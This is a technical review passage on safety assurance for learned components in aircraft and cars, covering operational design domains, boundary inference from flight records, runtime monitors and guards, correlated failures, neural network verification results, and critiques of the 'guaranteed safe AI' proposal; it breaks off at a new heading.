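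The car industry's comparable document is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It extends the industry's existing standards on faults (ISO 26262) and performance limits (ISO 21448) to AI. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, manage each dataset through its own life cycle, and combine the evidence in an assurance argument. AMLAS follows much the same order, and in both, engineers derive the boundary from the vehicle and its use before anyone collects data.

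In its paper, EASA also expects developers to detect inputs that fall outside the boundary and keep the operation safe when they occur, a task it considers fairly simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for images. Because there was so little experience with learned components, the agency said it would at first accept none at levels A or B, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. A detector that was the only thing keeping an aircraft off an occupied pad would probably be too critical under this limit, so its designers would have to add a second safeguard before they could use it.

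### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. It adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

Binding rules are further behind. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and accepted comments until March 2026. In September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet published its responses, and a second proposal was to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. The boundary remains central to EASA's approach. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also in September, EASA (2026) described AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its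 declared operational domain". It suggested that regulators ask applicants where that domain ends and what the system should not be used for.

A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working on a standard since 2019. Its 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describe a draft limited to models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. Engineers could use the draft for aircraft only up to level C. For air traffic management, it went one criticality level higher than EASA's 2024 guidance. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. At that point the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

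One slide equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. That can be right if each threshold applies to a particular hazard under particular conditions, but not if it applies only to the overall error rate.

Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, finds that EASA requires certain properties of an ODD but gives no format or method for defining one. Developers who want to follow EASA's guidance therefore have to choose their own. Werner proposes a table based on ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying the ODDs of automated vehicles, and processes for writing the necessary documents. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which Werner wrote with colleagues, also combines a table with such processes.

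### A boundary for takeoff

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, work through an aviation ODD in detail, and the joint committee is building on their approach. They sort parameters into three groups: environmental parameters, such as weather, brightness and blur; operational parameters, such as altitude, speed and pitch; and system health parameters, which specify whether the component must still work with, for example, a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. The last group matters because software can act on faulty sensor data, as the flight-control software did in the 737 MAX crashes.

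Engineers give each parameter a range and, where relevant, a distribution showing how often its values occur. Together the ranges describe a box with one dimension per parameter, but the real domain is usually only part of the box because the parameters depend on one another. A car's speed and turning radius each have a range, for example, but its tightest possible turn depends on its speed. Christensen and colleagues call the list of parameters and ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations between parameters its ontology. The number of corners, where every parameter is at one of its limits, doubles with each added parameter. A box with 10 parameters has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, corners, and someone has to work out which of them can occur.

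In Kaakai and colleagues' example, engineers want a learned component for the takeoff phase. They start from the flight envelope of the whole aircraft, expressed in altitude and Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound. For takeoff they allow

0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4 and −1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft

This is the ODD of the constituent, aviation engineers' term for the trained model plus the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The engineers have too little data on takeoffs below sea level to train a model, so they limit the model itself to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The constituent still has to handle a takeoff at −500 feet, perhaps by switching to a conventional function. This lets a team keep a learned model within the range of its data without restricting what the aircraft may do.

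The upper speed limit causes a different problem, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, the limit is right and the manual should include the exclusion. If they didn't, they have missed a requirement, and the limit should be about Mach 0.5.

Kaakai and colleagues then classify the data that the component may meet. The examples below use the model's ODD, which starts at sea level.

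| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
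| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | A data error makes an outside point look like an inside one | The same point with the altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside on every listed parameter, but outside if the list were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

A point's category depends on whether the engineer is using the model's boundary or the constituent's. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but an ordinary condition for the constituent, which also covers lower altitudes. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model and a corner case for the constituent. The categories therefore help engineers decide which part of the system should handle an input.

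Novelty is the hardest category to handle. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. In the example, conditions at Mach 0.3 get the response suited to Mach 0.225. (The figures are only illustrative, because air would have to be implausibly hot to lower the Mach number by a quarter.) Altitude and Mach number are both within their limits, so checking them doesn't reveal the error, which occurs because the ODD omits air temperature.

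Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring during operation may not detect novelty data, because engineers would have included the relevant feature among the parameters if the system could detect it. Checking the output can help if the wrong response happens to fall outside a plausible range. Otherwise, the main defence is to search thoroughly for parameters during development. For data errors such as 20,000 feet becoming 2,000 feet, they suggest comparing inputs from independent sources.

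A man in grey standing on grey concrete is novelty data for the landing-site detector, because its operational design domain doesn't cover the contrast between a person and the ground. The aircraft couldn't check a limit on this contrast, because it would have to find the person before measuring it. The operator could instead control the contrast from the ground by requiring staff to wear orange and keeping passengers behind a fence until the aircraft has landed. A useful boundary may therefore include rules for people as well as limits on sensor readings.

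EASA counts an ODD that needs refining as a source of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Developers can reduce it with suitable data, but only if they record the relevant variables. Engineers cannot directly see an effect of temperature in a log of altitude and Mach number, however many flights it covers, although unexplained errors on hot days might make them suspicious.

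Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to discover some missing parameters and wrong limits only during testing or after the product enters service. They want developers to study outliers because an input outside the ODD may be one that the component should have covered, as with the cargo aircraft. They acknowledged that aviation standards did not yet have a process for validating such an ODD or for verifying that the evidence covers it. Industry teams were trying the approach on collision avoidance, flight termination and the spacing of landing aircraft.

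### Inferring a boundary from records

Older systems may have years of operational records but no written ODD. Christensen and colleagues try to recover the boundary from these records. Their method represents each recorded condition as a point whose coordinates are numerical parameters, then outlines the region the points occupy.

1. They separate the records that belong inside the domain from those known to lie outside it. They set some of the inside records aside for calibration and merge near-duplicates among the rest.
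2. They centre a smooth bump on each remaining inside record, or anchor. The height of the bump at a condition x, written αᵢ(x), is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. They set the width of each bump from the spacing of the data. If d̃ is the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, the greatest width is d̃ × √(ln N), where N is the number of anchors. Isolated anchors get much narrower bumps. Along any one parameter, an anchor five median gaps from its neighbour gets about 8% of the greatest width.
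4. They combine the bumps into a single score, called the affinity: α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)). If two bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at x and the others are negligible there, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
5. They check the affinity at every record known to lie outside. If it is above a chosen limit, they shrink the bump that contributes most, and repeat until all such records are below the limit.
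6. They use conformal prediction on the records set aside to choose a threshold. A condition counts as inside if its affinity reaches the threshold. With an error budget of 10%, a new condition drawn in the same way as the records has at most a 10% chance of wrongly falling outside.

The method can capture dependencies that nobody wrote down. If pilots always slow down near the ground, the records will contain no fast, low approaches, and the outline will bend to exclude them. Christensen and colleagues merge repeated records before drawing the outline, so the method does not estimate the operational profile. They keep the counts separately as evidence of how well the data cover the region.

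They first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew, and compared it with a convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around the points. Each score below is the area shared by the inferred and true regions, divided by the total area the two cover together, so a perfect match scores 1.

| True domain | Method of Christensen and colleagues | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
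| Two separate blobs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana shape | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The hull scores slightly higher on the ring, but it fills in the hole. If the hole represented a dangerous combination of speed and altitude, the hull would include it in the permitted range. The bumps extend slightly past the edges of the ring, but their errors are on average less than half as far from the true boundary as the hull's.

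A convex hull is a weak baseline for shapes like these. On the two-dimensional tests, the new method was nearly as accurate as the best of several established statistical methods. Its advantages for certification are that the same records always give the same boundary, whatever order engineers load them in and whatever units they use. The method also needs no second neural network, which would require its own ODD.

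Christensen and colleagues ran a realistic test of the method on experimental collision avoidance systems for aircraft. They had 622,110 anchors for the system that advises climbing or descending and 385,925 for the one that advises turning. Engineers already knew the intended domains, so the researchers could compare them with the inferred ones. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside a domain were inside it. But at the threshold for a 10% error budget, the method identified only 59% of the conditions inside the first system's domain and 46% of those inside the second's.

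The 10% budget applies only to new conditions drawn in the same way as the records, so these figures are consistent with it. The researchers drew half their test conditions evenly from slightly widened parameter ranges, and the recorded flights didn't cover large parts of those ranges. A boundary inferred from records can therefore be much narrower than the conditions the system was built for, even with several hundred thousand records. A boundary that is too narrow is safer than one that is too wide, but this one would close about half the intended domain to an operator.

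In another test on the climb-or-descend data, the researchers declared part of the domain off limits. A convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new conditions from that part. The researchers' method wrongly accepted 4.2% without recorded examples of forbidden conditions and 0.55% with them. But someone had to supply those examples, and the guarantee covers only them.

The method's most serious limitation is that it finds where a system has operated, which may differ from where it is safe. Christensen and colleagues say that the inferred ODD includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and omits valid conditions that don't. They have not tested what happens when records are mislabeled or when conditions change between development and use. The outline can also be unreliable when data are sparse. In a sparse five-dimensional test at a fixed threshold, the standard width rule gave a match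 of at most 0.029, compared with up to 0.591 for narrower bumps.

The method also cannot find a parameter that nobody recorded. Suppose a vertiport operator logged height, speed, tilt and sun angle for 10,000 approaches. The method could outline the usual combinations of those four, but it could not include clothing, which the operator had not logged. If the detector had missed a man in grey on some approaches and nobody had noticed, the method would count those approaches as evidence of normal operation.

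Christensen and colleagues present the inferred ODD as one piece of evidence in a safety case and as support for ODDs written by experts. This seems the right use for it, because an engineer who had forgotten that speed and height are related would see that in the inferred ODD, and an expert who knew about grey clothing could add what the records lack.

### The model's own domain

Both approaches describe the boundary in terms that people chose, such as altitude, weather and speed. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object that a network's real domain may be quite different, because the network receives arrays of numbers and does not understand the setting. They show a photograph in which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. A human driver would be very unlikely to make this mistake, and few engineers would think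 to list murals in an ODD for city driving.

Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that fog or rain will be as difficult for a network as for a person. A boundary based on human difficulty could therefore exclude light rain that the network handles well and include a painted wall that it handles poorly.

Their more serious example is the 2018 death of a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian and lost information about the person's path as it did so. This case supports their argument less well than the mural does, because a person pushing a bicycle is easy to describe in words. Careful requirements could have covered the situation without any insight into how the network represents the world.

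Ryan and McDermid think tightening the written ODD, testing more edge cases and adding training data will at best "plug a few more holes". The cost may be out of proportion to the benefit, and the extra work may give engineers false confidence. They propose designing the component with a human description of the domain, then examining the trained model to find where its actual domain differs. Engineers would use these differences to refine the description and analyse the hazards. They would retrain the model only if a difference posed a severe risk and they had no better way to deal with it.

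Interrogating the landing-site detector might mean generating thousands of images of people in different clothes and poses on different surfaces, then looking for patterns in the misses. This could well reveal the problem with grey on grey before anyone is hurt. EASA's guidance already includes a modest version of this idea, a worked procedure in which developers study the cases with unusually high errors, identify the regions of the ODD where they occur, and propose limitations or changes to the system. But developers will miss an effect of clothing if they look only at the declared parameters or if their generator never varies the clothes.

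Ryan and McDermid identify translation as a substantial difficulty. The model's internal representation is numerical, but safety engineers need an approximate description of it in real-world terms, such as "people in grey on concrete". If a hundred missed images have nothing in common that a person could name, which might happen, the engineers would know that a gap exists but couldn't tell an operator how to avoid it. Retraining adds to the work because a new version of the model may have different gaps, and a substantial change would force engineers to revisit the safety analysis and perhaps the design.

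Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible their approach is, but their objection is a good reason to distrust a boundary that engineers have checked only against human intuition. It is a weaker reason to give up written boundaries, which their own proposal starts from. A vertiport operator can act on a rule that ground staff must wear orange, but not on a list of pixel patterns that the detector gets wrong.

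## Monitors, guards and proofs that hold a component to its boundary

Once engineers have written an operating boundary, they need a way to keep the component inside it, or to keep people safe when it leaves. They can work on this without understanding what the component learned in training. They can monitor its inputs and surroundings, add a guard that replaces its unsafe outputs, or try to prove in advance what it will do for every input in a stated set.

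### A flight test of a boundary monitor

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a monitor for its landing-site detector and tested it in flight in October 2022. Torens and colleagues describe the monitor, which compares height, speed, camera angle and position with the detector's declared limits. The navigation unit reports height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the monitor subtracts the ground elevation from a stored terrain map to get height above ground. An error in the map would shift the boundary by the same amount.

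A second monitor examines the images. It calculates their brightness, their colour saturation, the share of the picture that contains edges, and their entropy, a measure of how varied the grey levels are, which the team used as a stand-in for contrast. The monitor compares these values with fixed limits and with their distribution in the training images. To assess all four together, the team used the Mahalanobis distance:

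D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x holds the four values for a new image, μ holds their averages in training, and S describes how the values vary together. If dark training images usually had few edges, a dark image full of edges gets a larger distance than a dark image with few. Engineers choose a cut-off distance beyond which images are rejected. A stricter cut-off should improve the detector's results on the remaining images, but it leaves the aircraft without an answer more often.

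In the test flights, a drone stood in for the air taxi and mannequins stood in for people. Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke a limit. One flew at 80 metres, one at 10 metres, two with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, and two at 15 metres per second, one of which was also too low. The team's sample of 587 hand-labelled images gave these scores:

| Images counted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
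| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the declared limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Excluding images beyond the limits cut the share of missed mannequins from 49% to 13%. This is good evidence that the limits ruled out conditions the detector handles badly, although the size of the improvement depends on how many flights broke a limit.

A miss rate of 13% is still far too high for a decision to land. Some of the misses might have been harmless. The team counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two covered, so a badly placed box counted as a miss even though it would still have stopped a landing. The team calculated the scores from recorded images and had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. In their design, a pilot gets a warning light and a count of recently rejected images, and can look at the video. An air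 taxi without a pilot would need some other response.

For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so checks on height, speed and angle would not have detected the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also much the same as on other flights. The edge measure was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 on the comparison flights, so a simple threshold would have separated them perfectly. But the team chose this fault itself, and a monitor using that threshold could miss others. It would probably let through an image of a man in grey on grey concrete, because he barely changes the number of edges in the whole picture.

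### The limits of detecting unfamiliar inputs

The DLR team chose its four image properties after interviewing perception experts. A more ambitious approach, called out-of-distribution detection, doesn't require anyone to name the properties. An algorithm learns what familiar inputs look like and rejects the rest. It has to learn from familiar examples alone, because the unfamiliar inputs appear only in use.

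Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs is impossible in several settings, but also found that some of the conditions behind the proofs may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, investigated which assumptions make it possible, starting with the case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs occupy regions that never overlap. They proved that no algorithm can always learn where the familiar region ends, even with no limit on how many examples it may collect, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many possible regions. For example, the space between two training images might belong to either region.

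Further assumptions change the answer:

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Can an algorithm learn to detect unfamiliar inputs? | Can engineers know in advance how many examples are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance τ separates the two regions | Yes | Yes, if the size of the familiar region has a known limit |
| The probability density of one kind of input changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
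| The familiar region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The familiar region is convex and its inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

A minimum-distance method accepts an input only if it lies within a distance τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it wrongly rejects familiar ones until the examples cover the whole region. Covering four measurements at ten steps each takes 10⁴ examples, which is practical, but covering 20 measurements takes 10²⁰.

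Someone also has to choose τ, the smallest difference that matters, and that choice is part of a boundary. Garov and Chaudhuri note that existing detectors perform reasonably well on standard benchmarks, and suggest that real data may have helpful properties such as separation. To rely on this at a vertiport, engineers would need evidence that the images there have those properties too.

A component can also get familiar inputs wrong and unfamiliar ones right. The network might miss men in grey even though its training images include them, and it might easily detect a man in orange on a snowy pad even though that scene is unfamiliar.

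Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the network is about each answer. Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to such estimates, but only for data like the calibration data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, add measurements of the surroundings. In their example, a self-parking car must not hit a pedestrian while moving. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian behind an object, and trace it back to conditions such as fog, poor light and speed. A Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by probabilities, combines these conditions with evidence about the data, the model and the tests. As the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions, and the Bayesian network calculates the probability of correct behaviour and how uncertain that probability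 is.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also derive a boundary from monitoring. They use simulated runs to train a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of thresholds, and read new limits from it. One rule puts the car outside its boundary above 43.79 kilometres per hour in certain conditions of light, fog and sun. Another rule, for the same conditions, allows speeds above 56.64 kilometres per hour if there is little rain. In those conditions, a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour on a dry day would be both inside and outside its boundary. An engineer would have to resolve such conflicts before using the rules. The tree can also set limits only on parameters that someone gave it.

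### How a guard takes over

A guard can work without any boundary on the learned component's inputs. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a drone that has a learned controller and is safe as long as it stays within a geofence, an approved block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. ASTM F3269-21, a standard practice in aviation, calls this arrangement runtime assurance.

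1. Engineers define the unsafe outcome, here crossing the fence.
2. They work out how much room a recovery needs. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that can brake at 3 metres per second squared stops in 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres. A reaction delay of half a second adds 7.5 metres. A further 5 metres for errors in the measured position makes 50.
3. In flight, the learned controller issues commands while the monitor tracks position and speed through its own navigation system.
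4. If the drone comes within 50 metres of the fence at full speed and is still heading for it, a switch gives control to a simple program that brakes and flies back towards the middle.
5. The learned controller regains control only under a rule set in advance, for example once the drone is 70 metres from the fence. With a single threshold for both changes, control could pass rapidly back and forth.

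Torens and colleagues point out that the standard leaves the thresholds and switching rules to its users. To choose them, users must define an operating boundary for the guard itself. For example, the braking figure might hold only in winds below a certain speed, and a stronger tailwind could carry the drone over the fence.

With this guard, engineers don't need to know why the learned controller flew towards the fence, because their argument covers every command the controller could issue. Evidence for the guard therefore remains valid when developers retrain the controller, though the guard may have to act more or less often.

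Guards suit tasks where, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, a result is difficult to construct but simpler to check. For example, a drone may need a learned planner to find a fast route through wind and traffic, but a short geometric calculation can check that the route stays inside the fence, and engineers can verify that calculation by conventional means. A guard protects only against the hazard it checks, so a drone that stays inside its fence can still land on someone.

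### Why guards are weaker for perception

To check the detector's answer that a pad is empty, a guard has to determine whether anyone is on it. That is the detector's own task, so checking the answer is as hard as producing it.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a system's model of its surroundings, such as where people and vehicles are, from its model of how things move. Engineers can write the motion model by hand, using the physics of braking and acceleration, and build a well-verified guard on it. But if the guard takes positions from a learned perception system that has missed a pedestrian, it will treat the road as clear even though its calculations are correct.

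In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, perception failed even though the sensors responded. Bloomfield and Rushby give the sequence. The car's radar classified the pedestrian as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classified the pedestrian as "other" at 5.2 seconds and "vehicle" at 4.2, then alternated between the two until 2.7 seconds. In the last 2.6 seconds, the classification changed to "bicycle", then "unknown", then "bicycle" again. A guard using the same tracking would have had no path to check.

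A guard that kept clear of every solid object, whatever its category, might have done better. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simplified model of this kind, with a safety box around each object, but warn that credible assurance for it is hard to provide.

Emergency braking with conventional sensors is easier to assure but crude. It mainly prevents forward collisions, whereas a US study of 5.9 million accidents sorted them into 37 categories. One counter-argument is that an accident can have many causes but the last second allows few responses, essentially braking or swerving, so the guard doesn't need to recognise the cause. This is fairly persuasive for slow traffic, but less so on a fast road, where sudden braking can cause an accident.

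Designers can sometimes remove the need for perception by changing the operation. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track. Similarly, a vertiport operator could fence the pad, put a switch on the gate, and allow aircraft to land only if the gate had stayed closed since staff last checked the pad. The guard would read a switch instead of interpreting a picture, but it would not detect someone who climbed the fence.

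### Layers of protection and small ODDs

Nuclear plants use several layers of protection so that the crudest one rarely has to act. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system brings it back if it strays towards a limit, and a strongly assured shutdown system acts if the other two fail. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for learned components. If a self-driving car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, an emergency backup that detects only an obstruction would brake hard at the last moment. A second learned system that also treats the object as an unknown obstruction could change lanes earlier. The assurance comes from the backup, and the second learned system only has to make the backup's interventions rare enough to tolerate.

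They also propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small, situation-specific micro-ODDs, each with its own backup guard. In dense traffic, forward-looking radar could trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and slow the car. A separate detector would identify the current situation and select the matching guard. Each guard would then need to work only in conditions that suit its sensors, which should reduce false alarms and late reactions.

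This could help with the last 20 metres of a landing, which are outside the DLR detector's limits. Designers could treat them as a separate micro-ODD, in which a laser scanner checks whether anything is standing on the flat pad, although it might miss a person lying down.

The detector that chooses the guard needs strong assurance, because a wrong choice could leave the aircraft with a guard unsuited to the conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is simple enough for conventional software, or for a learned component that can credibly be trusted. That seems plausible for height above a pad, which an aircraft can measure directly, but less so for "dense traffic", which has no precise threshold. The idea is still a design proposal, and it requires engineers to define more boundaries.

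### When both parts fail together

Suppose a detector fails on one approach in 1,000, and so does a second system meant to catch its failures. The probability that both fail on the same approach is

P(both fail) = P(detector fails) × P(second system fails, given that the detector has failed)

If the failures are independent, the second system still misses one in 1,000 of the detector's failures, and the pair fails once in a million approaches. If it instead misses 10% of them, the pair fails once in 10,000 approaches (0.001 × 0.1), a hundred times as often, even though each part is as reliable as before.

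Parts can be correlated like this without sharing any equipment. For example, low sun might make one approach in 100 difficult, and two separately built detectors might each fail on 10% of the difficult approaches and never on the others. Each detector would then fail once in 1,000 approaches overall. Even if the detectors failed independently of each other on the difficult approaches, both would fail on 1% of them, or once in 10,000 approaches overall.

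Software engineers met this problem when they tried multiversion programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions fail independently, each with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per execution, at least two will be wrong at once with a probability of about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution per second, the system would fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Without the assumption of independence, that probability could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻².

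In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level, and other researchers' experiments had similar results.

Such experiments can refute independence but cannot establish it for ultra-reliable systems. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 10⁵ hours and coincident failures occur about once in 10⁷ hours. A 100-year test would probably show no coincident failures, and an engineer who then assumed independence would overstate the reliability by a factor of several hundred.

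Testing a guard directly leads to the same difficulty. By the 3/n rule, engineers have to see the guard catch about 30 of the detector's failures in a row to show that it misses no more than 10% of them. If the detector fails once per 1,000 approaches, collecting 30 failures takes about 30,000 approaches. Showing that the guard misses no more than one failure in 1,000, as independence would imply, takes 3,000 failures and about 3 million approaches. Testing the pair as a whole for one failure in a million would take just as many approaches, so splitting the system in two saves no testing.

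Knight and Leveson studied programs that people wrote, but networks trained on similar images could plausibly share weaknesses too. Some scenes are also hard for any camera. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of different perception systems are more reliable than their members, but say it is difficult to estimate how much diversity helps in a particular case. Equipment that works in a different way gives a better reason to expect different failures. For example, low sun doesn't affect a gate switch. In the DLR test, the detector and its monitors ran on one onboard computer, so a single hardware fault could have stopped them all.

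### Proofs over a stated set of inputs

Testing checks a neural network only on the inputs that engineers try, whereas in formal verification they attempt to prove a statement about every input in a set, for example that the output stays below 1.5 whenever the input is between 0 and 2. The attempt ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

A network with two neurons shows how it works. For an input x, let the first neuron compute a = max(0, x) and the second b = max(0, x − 1), and let the output be a − b. When x is between 0 and 2, a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1. Treating the two ranges separately, the output could be as high as 2 − 0 = 2, which is not good enough to prove the limit of 1.5. So the program splits the range of x:

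| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Highest possible a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 |

The three rows show that the output never exceeds 1.5, although x can take infinitely many values. The true maximum is 1. The leading tools also split the problem into cases, but they bound each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, which gives tighter results and needs fewer cases.

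Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its design used a very large lookup table, which researchers proposed compressing into neural networks. The standard set has 45 networks of 300 neurons each, with five inputs describing the state of the two aircraft. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can state a boundary as a range for each of the five inputs. A property might require, for example, that the network never output "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The first attempts to verify ten such properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) allowed each tool 116 seconds per problem.

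Properties of this kind concern a single piece of advice. In flight, each turn changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next input, so a series of individually acceptable turns might still end in a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this whole cycle by working backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They started with a simplified version of the system that rounded positions and speeds, then refined the rounding until they found cases in which the original system also collides. Although their result applies to networks compressed from an early prototype, it shows that engineers can verify properties of a network without having shown that the aircraft stay apart.

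The 2026 competition covered much larger networks, but often with narrower properties:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | What the property covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft positions, headings and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of at most 1/255 in each pixel value |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | Small ranges of position and heading, with some variation in the image |
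| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to the pixels of chosen test images |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them |

Each pixel property covers only one picture and slight variations in its pixel values. A proof about a photograph of a man in orange might show that the network still detects him if any of the pixels change by one brightness step. It would not cover a photograph taken after he had moved a metre to the left.

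The taxiing example gets closer to a usable boundary. The controller is joined to a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Engineers can then state the boundary in metres and degrees. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and two numbers can't represent every puddle or shadow on a real taxiway.

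Proofs also still take a lot of computing time. To build one set of problems, researchers ran the competition's winning tool on six image classifiers trained to make verification feasible. The tool timed out on 5% of 60,000 problems, even with 1,000 seconds for each. For one network, which classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, the tool could prove only 66.0% of images safe from every permitted change.

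The tools can be wrong. Of the 13 that took part, eight gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner made one such error, and the least reliable tool made 955. Vibecheck, whose developers had AI write its code, came second with no recorded errors. In the long term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that other programs can check, which would suit assurance much better than a result alone.

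Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argued that formal methods could handle a network only if it had few neurons or few of its inputs varied, and recommended statistical guarantees instead. Tools have advanced since then, but faster software is less able to overcome the paper's other objection, that learned components often lack a specification to prove. To check the DLR network, a tool would still need a definition of "person".

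### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

A group of researchers wants to extend formal guarantees from single networks to the behaviour of whole AI systems. Their proposal for "guaranteed safe AI", which Bloomfield and Rushby quote, has three core components: "a formal safety specification, a world model, and a verifier". The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has an associated programme called Safeguarded AI.

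At the landing site, the specification might require that the aircraft never descend onto a person. The world model would describe how people move, how the aircraft responds to commands and how the camera fails. The verifier would have to show that the specification holds in that model, or holds with a stated probability if the model includes random events.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this approach covers only three of the eight steps in critical-systems engineering. The world model describes the environment (step 1), the specification states the safety requirements (step 4) and the verifier carries out verification (step 7). They accept that the other steps may be implicit, but want explicit attention to hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which they consider the most important, difficult and failure-prone.

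The landing site shows why those steps matter. If nobody thinks of a person hidden under an awning, the world model will have no awnings, and the verifier can prove that the aircraft is safe in a world without them. A more powerful verifier would not find the omission. Similarly, a safety proof for the Boeing 737 MAX would have been flawed if it had used Boeing's mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond.

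This reply does not show that guaranteed safety is impossible, and Bloomfield and Rushby's list of steps makes it easy to miss an advantage of the proposal. Writing a formal world model requires people to state their assumptions in a form that others can inspect, and a monitor could check some of those assumptions in operation. If the model assumes winds below 10 metres per second, for example, an aircraft can measure the wind, although it cannot measure whether the model leaves out awnings.

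### Which methods can supply a boundary

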